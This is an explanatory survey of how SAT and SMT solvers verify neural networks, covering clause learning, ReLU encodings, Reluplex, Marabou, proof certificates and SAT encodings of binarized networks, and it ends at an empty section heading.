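# SAT and SMT solvers as engines for neural network verification

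## How SAT and SMT solvers work, and how a network becomes a query

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. Testing checks only finitely many inputs, while a verifier covers a whole region of inputs, usually an infinite one. It either proves that no input in the region makes the network break a given rule, or it produces an input that does. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues trace the first attempts to the early 2000s, when the motive was mostly avionics. They attribute the later revival to the discovery that minimal changes to a correctly classified input can make a network misclassify it.

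Many verifiers take their search method from SAT and SMT solvers, which engineers have long used to check hardware and software. A SAT solver decides whether a formula over true/false variables can be made true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain statements from a mathematical theory, such as linear inequalities over real numbers.

Most of the networks in question pass numbers from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common activation in verified networks is the ReLU, which maps z to max(0, z). A ReLU has two linear pieces, called phases. It is active when its output equals its input and inactive when its output is zero.

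### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and it asks whether some input in the region produces a forbidden output. Leofante and colleagues write the desired property as a statement about all inputs: for every x and y, if pre(x) holds and y is the network's output on x, then post(y) holds. A solver looks for a violation, so it receives the opposite:

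pre(x) ∧ y = N(x) ∧ ¬post(y)

SAT means some values satisfy this formula, and their value of x is a counterexample. UNSAT means no such values exist, which proves the property. The names can confuse newcomers because UNSAT is usually the answer people want.

Local robustness is the standard example. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. For an image classifier, the region is a small box around one picture, and the forbidden outputs are those where some other label scores at least as high as the right one. If the classifier recognizes ten digits, it is common to pose nine separate queries, one for each wrong label.

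### From DPLL to clause learning

SAT solvers take a formula in conjunctive normal form as input. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and the formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal in every clause true. A translation that adds variables to stand for subformulas can put any Boolean formula in this form without making it much longer.

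The form makes one kind of deduction very fast. If all the literals of a clause but one are false, the remaining one must be true. Solvers apply this rule, called unit propagation, repeatedly, because each forced value may force another. The DPLL algorithm, which Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland devised in the early 1960s, propagates until nothing more follows, then guesses a value for an unassigned variable and propagates again. If all the literals of a clause become false, which is called a conflict, the algorithm goes back to its latest guess and tries the other value. If both values fail, it goes back one guess further. In the worst case, it tries exponentially many combinations of values.

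Take a formula that contains these three clauses among others:

(¬s ∨ t), (¬t ∨ u), (¬t ∨ ¬u)

Suppose the solver has set p and q, two variables unrelated to these clauses, to true, and now sets s to true. The first clause forces t, and the second forces u. Both literals in the third clause are now false, which is a conflict. DPLL responds by setting s to false. If a conflict elsewhere in the formula later makes it change q, it may set s to true again and repeat the same deductions until it reaches the same conflict. The same can happen after it changes p. With two irrelevant variables, the solver can reach this conflict four times, and with twenty, more than a million times.

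Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, removes the repetition. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced it in 1996, and it is now the standard method of SAT solvers. The solver records why each variable has its value in an implication graph, where arrows run from the causes of each forced value to the value itself. In this example, an arrow runs from s to t, and arrows run from t to u and to the violated clause. Neither p nor q appears in this part of the graph.

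After a conflict, the solver works backwards through the graph by resolution, a rule that merges two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and drops that variable. It starts from the violated clause (¬t ∨ ¬u). The value of u came from (¬t ∨ u), so the solver merges the two clauses on u and gets (¬t). This conflict clause follows from the original formula whatever values p and q take, and the solver adds it permanently. Since the formula's first clause makes t a consequence of s, the new clause also rules out s. Another resolution step would have given (¬s), which is also true but weaker, because the solver could still set t to true when s is false.

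A CDCL solver also uses the conflict clause to decide how far to backtrack. It returns to the earliest point at which the new clause forces a value, which can be several guesses back. The clause (¬t) has only one literal, so the solver undoes s, q and p, sets t to false permanently, and resumes. If the clause had also contained a literal that depended on p, the solver would have kept its choice for p and undone only what came after it.

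Practical solvers also restart often, discarding all current guesses but keeping the learned clauses, and search again with better information about which variables matter. To save memory, they delete learned clauses that have been of little use. Neither practice affects the correctness of the answer. Each learned clause follows from earlier ones by resolution, so a solver that returns UNSAT can output a list of steps for a separate program to check.

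### Adding arithmetic

A network computes with real numbers, which a SAT solver cannot represent directly. DPLL(T) extends the search to a theory T, here linear arithmetic over the reals, by dividing the work. A Boolean variable stands in for each inequality. The SAT solver searches over the stand-ins, and a theory solver checks whether the inequalities that they represent can hold together. Leofante and colleagues illustrate this with the formula

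x ≥ y ∧ (y > 0 ∨ x > 0) ∧ y ≤ 0

which becomes A ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ ¬B. The Boolean part has a solution with A and C true and B false. The theory solver then looks at x ≥ y, x > 0 and y ≤ 0, finds values for them, and the answer is SAT.

If the first inequality is reversed, so that A stands for x ≤ y, the Boolean formula stays the same and the SAT solver proposes the same solution. But x ≤ y, x > 0 and y ≤ 0 contradict each other, so the theory solver returns the clause (¬A ∨ B ∨ ¬C), which forbids that combination. Adding this clause leaves the Boolean formula with no solution, and the answer is UNSAT. CDCL(T) is this procedure with a clause-learning SAT solver. Modern versions consult the theory solver before the assignment is complete, and it may also report values that the arithmetic forces.

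For linear inequalities, the theory solver usually runs a form of the simplex method, an algorithm from linear programming. It keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable, and equations that express some variables in terms of others. If a variable on the left of an equation is outside its bounds, the algorithm looks for a variable on the right whose value can still change within its own bounds, swaps the two (a pivot), and updates the values.

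Suppose y = a + b, with a ≤ 0, b ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5. The bounds on a and b limit y to 1 or less, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5 regardless of the query's other constraints. The solver can therefore build a conflict clause from these three bounds alone. Keeping the clause short is useful because a clause with fewer literals rules out more of the search.

### Encoding a ReLU, and a small query solved

The weighted sums in a network are linear equations already, so only the activations need special treatment. For a ReLU with input z and output a, the encoding is a choice between two linear cases:

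(z ≥ 0 ∧ a = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ a = 0)

Both cases apply at z = 0, but both give a = 0, so the overlap is harmless. In clause form, a Boolean variable r can represent which case applies: if r is true, then z ≥ 0 and a = z; if r is false, then z ≤ 0 and a = 0. The size of the whole formula grows linearly with the number of neurons and connections. The formula describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks use rounded floating-point numbers, so a proof about the formula may not hold for the running program.

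A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the search at work. Its input x lies in [-1, 1], and it computes

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(-x), y = a + b

so y is the absolute value of x. Katz and colleagues use the same network as their example, though they query it on [0, 1], where it simply copies its input. The query here is whether y ≥ 1.5 is possible. It plainly is not, but a solver has to derive this from the constraints.

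Suppose the solver first splits on a and tries the inactive case, so a = 0 and x ≤ 0. If b is also inactive, then y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5, and the theory solver returns the clause "a is active or b is active". The SAT solver must now make b active, so b = -x. Since x is at least -1, b is at most 1, and so is y. This is the same contradiction as in the simplex example, and it gives the clause "a is active or b is inactive". Resolving the two clauses on b leaves the single literal "a is active", in the same way that (¬t) was produced above.

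In the remaining half, a is active, so a = x and x ≥ 0. If b is active, y = x - x = 0, and if b is inactive, y = x, which is at most 1. Both cases contradict the query, and the solver has no choices left to revise, so it returns UNSAT.

| Phase of a | Phase of b | Possible x | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | active | -1 to 0 | 1 |
| active | active | 0 | 0 |
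| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | 1 |

Two of the four rows contain only the point x = 0, and a solver that tracks bounds can skip them. At the start, both ReLUs are unstable, meaning that the known bounds on their inputs do not determine their phases. Once the solver sets a to inactive, x lies between -1 and 0, so the input of b lies between 0 and 1 and b equals its input. The solver therefore does not need a second split. If the region were 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1, neither ReLU would be unstable, and one linear problem would decide the query without any split.

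### Why the problem is hard

Each unstable ReLU has two possible phases, so n of them allow up to 2^n phase patterns. Fixing a pattern makes every constraint linear, and linear programming can decide the remaining problem in polynomial time, but there can be too many patterns to check one by one. The ACAS Xu networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a standard test for verifiers, have 300 ReLUs each. If all of them were unstable, there would be about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Many patterns would contradict the arithmetic, as the table suggests, and a good solver excludes large groups of them at once. Katz and colleagues nevertheless report that the exponential growth of the plain disjunctive encoding occurs in practice as well as in theory, so the encoding is usable only for very small networks.

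No known method avoids this in general, because the problem is NP-complete. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly, and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. An algorithm that was fast on every verification query could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

To show hardness, Katz and colleagues turn formulas of 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with three literals per clause, into ReLU networks. Each Boolean variable becomes an input with value 0 or 1, and a negated variable becomes 1 - x. For a clause with literal values q₁, q₂ and q₃, a small piece of network computes

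c = 1 - ReLU(1 - q₁ - q₂ - q₃)

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and c is 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and c is 1. The output neuron adds up the values of all m clauses. The query is whether this sum can equal m, which is possible if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

However, network inputs range over real intervals, and the constraint that the paper uses to keep them near 0 or 1 also allows ½. For each input x, the paper requires ReLU(ε - x) + ReLU(x - 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a very small number. At x = ½ this expression is 0. If every variable is ½, each clause has a literal sum of 1.5, so every c is 1 and the query is SAT even for a formula that has no solution.

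Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out problems of this kind in the reduction and fix them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. One condition that works is ReLU(x - ½) + ReLU(½ - x) = ½. The left side is the absolute value of x - ½, which is the running example shifted by ½, and within [0, 1] it equals ½ only at 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange also correct the other half of the proof, membership in NP. Katz and colleagues propose the counterexample itself as the certificate, which is checked by running the network on it and inspecting the output. But they don't show that a suitable input can be written with few enough digits to guarantee a quick check. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU, and use a linear program to check whether some input fits it. Standard results on linear programs then limit the number of digits such an input needs. The theorem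 therefore stands, and the repaired proof explains more than the original because it shows that the difficulty lies in choosing the phases. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Restricting the architecture helps much less. The same paper proves that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when each weight and bias must be zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) extends the theory to recurrent networks and transformers.

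NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, so it does not by itself mean that solvers will fail on the networks people build. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers handle many large industrial formulas without trouble.

### How general-purpose solvers fared

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella made the first attempt around 2010, encoding multi-layer perceptrons, which are fully connected networks, for an existing SMT solver. They replaced the networks' smooth activation functions with piecewise linear approximations, and refined these whenever the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network. *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Tacchella, 2011) reported that the resulting formulas were hard for the best solvers of the day and that this limited what could be verified in practice. After a more extensive evaluation, Pulina and Tacchella (2012)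 called the domain an outstanding challenge for SMT solvers. According to Katz and colleagues, this approach could handle networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

The 2017 comparison by Katz and colleagues was not much more encouraging, though solvers have improved since. They ran eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks to check whether one output could reach a given constant, with a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the eight. Yices solved two, in 1 and 37 seconds, and MathSat solved the same two in 2,040 and 9,780 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, finished three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the five that timed out were the ones that needed case splits.

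All eight queries were satisfiable, so the solvers only had to find one phase pattern that worked rather than rule out every pattern, and they mostly failed. Katz and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of direct support for ReLUs and the use of exact rational arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating point. The experiment does not separate these two causes. It is also small, and Katz and colleagues were presenting a competitor, Reluplex, an SMT solver built for ReLU networks, which solved all eight queries. Gurobi's results are better evidence that case splitting was the obstacle, because it does not depend on exact arithmetic.

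In preliminary experiments for *Picid*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran cvc5, the successor to CVC4, on ACAS Xu queries, and it solved none of them in two hours. This result agrees with every earlier report, but they mention it only in passing, so it is unclear how many queries they tried or which encoding they used. Because cvc5 has a modern CDCL(T) engine, its failure suggests that clause learning alone does not make up for a theory solver with no special handling of ReLUs.

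## SMT solvers built for ReLU networks: Planet, Reluplex and Marabou

In 2017 two teams responded to these failures by building solvers around the ReLU itself. Linear programming deals exactly with everything in a ReLU network except the choice of phases, so they argued that a solver should postpone each case split as long as possible and use the properties of ReLUs to make most splits unnecessary. In principle, such a search always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Katz and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that covered only regions too small for any ReLU to change phase, or that checked a finite set of points on the assumption that the rest of the region behaved the same way.

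### Planet: a linear relaxation inside a SAT search

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, presented a solver called Planet, which adds a linear relaxation of every unstable ReLU to the query. For a ReLU with output a, whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the relaxation is:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

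The first two inequalities keep the output on or above both pieces of the ReLU. The third keeps it on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which the ReLU never rises above. Together they enclose a triangle that contains every input-output pair the ReLU can produce, along with some it cannot. For example, if z lies between -1 and 1, the triangle allows a = 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

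This relaxation settles the running example, where y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) on [-1, 1] and the query is whether y ≥ 1.5 is possible. The upper lines are a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 - x)/2. Adding them gives y ≤ 1, so the query is UNSAT and Planet needs no split. Separate bounds of a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1 would only give y ≤ 2, which doesn't rule out y ≥ 1.5. The relaxation gives a tighter bound because it bounds both neurons in terms of x.

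A narrower range for z gives a smaller triangle, so Planet tightens the bounds before it starts to search. It computes initial bounds by interval arithmetic, then uses linear programs that include the query's constraints to minimise and maximise each neuron's value. The new bounds give smaller triangles, which can tighten the bounds further, so Planet repeats the process until the improvements become small.

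Planet uses the SAT solver MiniSat to choose phases during the search. Before each new guess, a linear program checks whether the relaxation still has a solution under the phases chosen so far. If it has none, no completion of these choices can work, and Planet learns a conflict clause. Often only a few of the choices are responsible for the conflict. To find them, Planet lets solutions of the linear program violate the phase constraints and minimises the total violation. It then strictly enforces the most violated constraint and solves again, repeating this until no solution is left. The strictly enforced constraints are enough to cause the contradiction, so the clause needs to mention only their phases.

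Planet also infers phases without a linear program, by propagating bounds through the network after each choice. This serves the same purpose as unit propagation in a SAT solver, and the computation it requires grows only linearly with network size.

Ehlers first tested Planet on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It has six inputs, 40 linear neurons, a layer of max-pooling neurons (each outputs the largest of its four inputs), 19 ReLUs and two outputs. Ehlers measured how far the inputs of 100 examples could move before the prediction changed, which produced 500 queries with a limit of one hour each. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on their own. When Ehlers added Planet's relaxation to their input, Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases. The relaxation therefore helped greatly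 even without Planet's search. The search's contribution is harder to judge because Gurobi is highly optimised and Planet used GLPK, a slower open-source linear programming library.

The second test used a simplified network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Only 18 of its 1,341 nodes were ReLUs and 48 were max-pooling neurons. Planet took 107 seconds to prove that changing the pixels of one "3" by up to 8%, with those near the border held fixed, could not make the network classify it as a "4". At 12%, Planet timed out after four hours. Ehlers had to simplify the network because solving a single linear program for the original took more than 30 minutes.

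### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input, which the previous layer determines, and one for its output, which feeds the next layer. Just as simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds, Reluplex lets a ReLU's two variables temporarily violate the ReLU function. It can repair such a pair by setting the output to max(0, input) or, if the output is non-negative, by setting the input equal to it. If the variable to be changed is on the left of an equation, Reluplex first pivots to move it to the right.

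Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the absolute-value network with x in [0, 1] and a query for y between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

| Step | x | Input of a | a | Input of b | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise y to its lower bound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore y = a + b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair the ReLU of a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore input of a = x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
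| Restore input of b = -x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every constraint holds in the last row, so the answer is SAT with x = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to choose a phase. In larger networks, one repair can undo another and the process can loop. Reluplex therefore splits on a ReLU after repairing it five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues found by experiment.

Repairs can find a counterexample but cannot show that none exists, so Reluplex also relies on bound tightening, which uses each equation to derive new bounds from old ones. In the running example, y = a + b, y ≥ 1.5 and b ≤ 1 together give a ≥ 0.5. Since its output is positive, a is active, so x = a ≥ 0.5. The input of b is then at most -0.5, so b is inactive and outputs 0. That leaves y = a ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5 and refutes the query without a split. In the main experiments, Reluplex often had to split on only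 about 10% of the ReLUs before the bounds determined the phases of all the others.

These experiments used the ACAS Xu networks. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had stored its advisories in a table of more than 2 GB, which was hard to fit in certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

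Reluplex took between 2 and 93 seconds on each of the eight simple queries that defeated most general-purpose solvers. Katz and colleagues then tested ten realistic properties. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, using about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on four. Two properties for an aircraft directly ahead were easier. Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks tested, taking about eight hours in total for one and three and a half for the other. For another property, it found a real error, an input on which one network disagreed with the original table.

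Running time also depended heavily on the size of the region, because a larger region leaves more ReLUs unstable. Around one input, Reluplex proved local robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, but needed about four hours for δ = 0.1. Still, these networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could verify.

### Marabou: more bounds, fewer repairs

Marabou succeeded Reluplex in 2019. It replaced GLPK with its own simplex engine, supported other piecewise-linear activations such as max, and could split the input region and solve the parts in parallel. It also used the structure of the whole network to tighten bounds, whereas Reluplex had used one constraint at a time. In its first evaluation, on four cores, it was generally faster than Planet but slower than ReluVal, a verifier that relied more on whole-network reasoning.

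In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report that the next version of the tool runs bound propagation by default every time the search reaches a new state, and replaces the Reluplex repairs with a procedure called DeepSoI. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values are from satisfying each ReLU, then searches the relaxation for values that bring the total to zero. Any such values are a counterexample, and if it finds none, Marabou splits on the ReLU that appears to affect the total most.

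Marabou 2.0 also reduces the computation needed for each split. For each ReLU with input z and output a, it adds a variable d = a - z, which is never negative. The active phase then becomes the bound d ≤ 0 and the inactive phase becomes a ≤ 0, so a split changes only bounds and adds no equations. According to Wu and colleagues, this cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263.

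By 2024, little of the original Reluplex procedure remained in Marabou's default settings. Marabou still combined exact linear reasoning with case splits, but it did not yet have full clause learning, which Wu and colleagues listed as work in progress.

### Floating-point errors

Planet, Reluplex and Marabou all calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In standard double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. Errors are usually far smaller than this, but a solver may do millions of pivots, and a slightly wrong bound can make it discard a region that contains a counterexample. It would then return UNSAT for a property that does not hold, and a verifier that can do this is unsound.

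The early tools reduced this risk but did not remove it. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee soundness. Planet used a fixed safety margin of 0.0001 in its comparisons.

Running the network on the proposed counterexample easily exposes a false SAT answer. An UNSAT answer has no counterexample to run, so the solver has to supply a proof that a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou, using the Farkas lemma from linear programming.

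### Farkas certificates

A Farkas certificate is a weighted sum of constraints that yields an obvious contradiction. Marabou writes the linear part of a query as a set of equations, each with 0 on one side, together with a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ for each variable xᵢ. The certificate gives a weight to each equation. Adding the weighted equations produces a single one:

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ = 0

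The largest possible value of the left side is the sum of cᵢuᵢ over the positive coefficients plus the sum of cᵢlᵢ over the negative ones. If this value is below 0, the equation cannot hold, so the constraints have no solution. The lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever the linear constraints contradict each other, and the simplex method can construct them as it runs.

Suppose the running example is part of a larger network and, before tightening any bounds, the solver has set some unrelated ReLU c to active and then a to inactive. The certificate gives weight 1 to the equation a + b - y = 0 and weight 0 to all others. Since a ≤ 0, b ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5, the left side is at most 0 + 1 - 1.5 = -0.5, so it cannot equal 0.

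The same sum shows which choices caused the contradiction. The bound on y is part of the query, and b ≤ 1 follows from the input region because -x is at most 1. Only a ≤ 0 comes from a choice, and c does not appear in the sum, so the solver can learn the one-literal clause "a is active".

When a is active, x is at least 0, so the input of b is at most 0 and b ≤ 0. The same equation now gives at most 1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5. This time the bound on b depends on the phase of a, so the clause is "a is inactive". The two clauses contradict each other, so the query is UNSAT. A checker can confirm the whole argument in exact arithmetic with a few additions, comparisons and logical steps.

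Each bound derived from a ReLU, such as b ≤ 1, needs its own short proof, and a long search produces many of these proofs. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace each certificate back through the bounds it uses and delete any bounds that no proof needs. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

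### PICID: the certificate as a conflict clause

PICID applies this tracing to clause learning. In the design Isac and colleagues describe, the SAT solver CaDiCaL searches over one Boolean variable per ReLU phase, and Marabou acts as the theory solver. When Marabou refutes a set of choices, PICID traces the certificate back to the choices it depends on and gives CaDiCaL the resulting clause. Planet also looked for short clauses but had to solve further linear programs to find them, whereas PICID derives them from a certificate it already has.

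Isac and colleagues compared PICID with the proof-producing version of Marabou. Each ran on a single core, with a limit of 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and MNIST and 30 minutes for the other two benchmarks. Each cell below lists Marabou's number first and PICID's second. The mean times cover only queries that every tested configuration solved.

| Benchmark | Queries | SAT answers | UNSAT answers | Mean time for UNSAT (seconds) |
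|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 40 / 41 | 84 / 98 | 647 / 256 |
| cersyve | 20 | 10 / 9 | 8 / 9 | 253 / 90 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 576 / 626 | 204 / 249 | 115 / 19 |
| MNIST | 540 | 37 / 30 | 166 / 212 | 336 / 58 |

PICID gave more UNSAT answers than Marabou on every benchmark and was roughly three to six times as fast on most of them. The results for SAT are mixed. On MNIST, PICID found fewer counterexamples and took an average of 1,037 seconds on those that both solvers found, compared with 586 for Marabou. This pattern is consistent with how clause learning works. A proof has to exclude the whole search space, so every clause that removes part of it helps, while finding a counterexample depends more on searching the right region early. However, PICID also chooses its splits differently from Marabou, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the clauses.

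With 16 cores, PICID solved 154 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, 109 of them UNSAT. Its parallel workers do not yet share learned clauses.

Clauses from one query can also be reused in later, narrower queries, because a clause that holds for every input in a region also holds in every smaller region inside it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) carries clauses over in this way and uses a SAT solver to check them at each step of the later search. Searching for the largest safe δ around an input produces many such queries.

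### What proof checking caught

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Isac and colleagues checked these proofs with Carcara, an independent program that uses exact arithmetic. PICID tests a certificate before writing it. If the test fails, PICID marks the unsupported step in the proof as a gap, called a hole.

Carcara finished checking 514 single-core proofs, of which 510 were valid, three had holes and one was invalid. Isac and colleagues report that more than 99.9% were valid, but the counts in their table give 99.2%. Three of the four faulty proofs came from cersyve, whose networks have only 64 to 198 neurons, so numerical problems also occur in small networks.

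On one cersyve query, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou found a counterexample. The holes in PICID's proof marked the parts of the search where the error could have occurred. Across the single-core and parallel runs, Carcara also rejected the proofs for two queries that only PICID had declared UNSAT. The rejections leave those two answers unsupported but don't show that they are wrong. Without proofs, all three answers would have looked like any other UNSAT result.

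On ACAS Xu, checking took 173 seconds on average, on top of the 256 seconds for solving. Some proofs were too large to check within the time and memory limits. Nobody has formally verified the checker, Carcara, so it may contain errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a verified checker, but Isac and colleagues say that it lacks some basic optimisations and so works only for small networks. The proofs also leave out preprocessing, the simplifications that Marabou and PICID make before the search begins. If preprocessing alone settles a query, PICID produces no proof.

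## Binarized networks: verification with a SAT solver alone

Solvers for ReLU networks combine case splits with real-number arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. An alternative is to use a binarized network, which needs almost no such arithmetic. Its weights and activations can only be +1 or -1, so each neuron computes a Boolean function of its inputs. A SAT solver can therefore verify the network exactly, without a theory solver.

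Engineers developed binarized networks to save resources on phones and embedded devices. These networks can run up to 58 times faster than ordinary ones and need 32 times less memory, according to *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020). They are appealing for verification because a proof can apply to the program that actually runs, with no gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. Jia and Rinard had earlier used this gap to construct adversarial examples for real-valued networks that a verifier had declared robust, as they note in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020).

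However, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) prove in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* that verifying binarized networks is still NP-complete.

### From a neuron to a counting rule

Take a neuron with n inputs. An input multiplied by its weight gives +1 if the two agree and -1 if they differ. If k of them agree, the sum is k - (n - k) = 2k - n. The neuron adds a bias c and outputs +1 if the result is at least 0, which happens exactly when

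k ≥ (n - c)/2

Since k is a whole number, rounding the right side up to a whole number D changes nothing. Let +1 stand for true and -1 for false. An input x agrees with a weight of +1 when x is true, and with a weight of -1 when ¬x is true. The neuron's output is therefore true if and only if at least D of these n literals are true, a condition called a cardinality constraint.

Most binarized networks also apply batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each sum before the neuron takes its sign. If s is the weighted sum and b the neuron's own bias, the normalised value is

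α(s + b - μ)/σ + γ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from training, and α and γ are a learned scale and shift. Only the sign of this value matters. If α is positive, the value is at least 0 exactly when s + b - μ + σγ/α is, so all the real numbers combine into one bias, c = b - μ + σγ/α. If α is negative, the inequality reverses, and the output is true when at most (n - c)/2 literals are true. The printed formula in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) omits this reversal, but Jia and Rinard include it.

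In one example from Narodytska and colleagues, a neuron has weights +1 and -1, b = -0.5, α = 0.12, μ = -0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. This gives c ≈ 1.27, so k must be at least 0.37, which rounds up to 1. The neuron therefore computes x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.

A neuron with weights (+1, -1, +1) and zero bias needs k ≥ 1.5, so at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ must be true. Its output y is their majority, which takes six clauses:

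(¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ y), (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ y), (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ y)

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬y), (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬y), (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬y)

The first three force y to be true when two of the literals are true, and the last three force it to be false when two are false.

Listing every combination like this works only for small neurons. For a majority of 101 inputs, the list would contain about 4 × 10²⁹ clauses. Narodytska and colleagues instead use a sequential counter, which goes through the literals one at a time. It adds variables r(i, j), each of which is true if at least j of the first i literals are true. That happens if j of the first i - 1 literals are true, or if j - 1 of them are and literal i is true as well:

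r(i, j) ⇔ r(i-1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i-1, j-1))

Each equivalence takes at most four short clauses. The neuron's output equals r(n, D). The counter needs about n × D variables and four times as many clauses, so a neuron that computes the majority of 101 inputs needs roughly 5,000 variables and 20,000 clauses.

The output layer compares the scores of different labels. When one score is subtracted from another, inputs with the same weight for both labels cancel, leaving another cardinality constraint. Adding clauses for the input region and the forbidden labels turns the whole query into one Boolean formula.

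### The first SAT-based tools

Narodytska and colleagues tested this encoding on MNIST digits and two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with photographs as backgrounds. Their networks had 500 hidden neurons in four layers and correctly classified 95.7%, 71% and 70% of the test images, respectively. For each dataset, they took 200 correctly classified images and asked whether changing each pixel by at most 1, 3 or 5 grey levels could change the label. The formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average.

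With a limit of five minutes per query, the SAT solver Glucose solved 180 of the 200 MNIST queries for changes of one grey level, and an integer programming solver solved 130. On the photographic backgrounds, Glucose proved 138 images robust to changes of one level, 20 to changes of three levels and 3 to changes of five. It solved 104 queries at five levels, finding counterexamples for the other 101.

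They also tried splitting the network after its first layer. The solver proposes values for that layer, then checks whether the remaining layers can produce a wrong label from them. If not, it finds which of the values prevent a wrong label and rules out all other proposals that contain those values. This solved more queries on the two harder datasets but fewer on ordinary MNIST.

Cheng and colleagues developed their encoding independently and made the formula smaller by sharing counters. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights on some of their inputs, they count the same agreements there, so one counter can serve both. Finding the best way to share is NP-hard, so the tool uses a greedy search. Their queries also covered all possible inputs instead of a small region around one image. For example, they asked whether any image could score highly as both a stop sign and a priority road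 sign.

Sharing cut most solving times by more than half. For a traffic-sign network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the solver ran out of memory without sharing but found counterexamples in under ten minutes with it. Only two results were UNSAT, though, and one of them took 41 minutes with sharing, up from 31.

### Solvers that count, and networks trained for them

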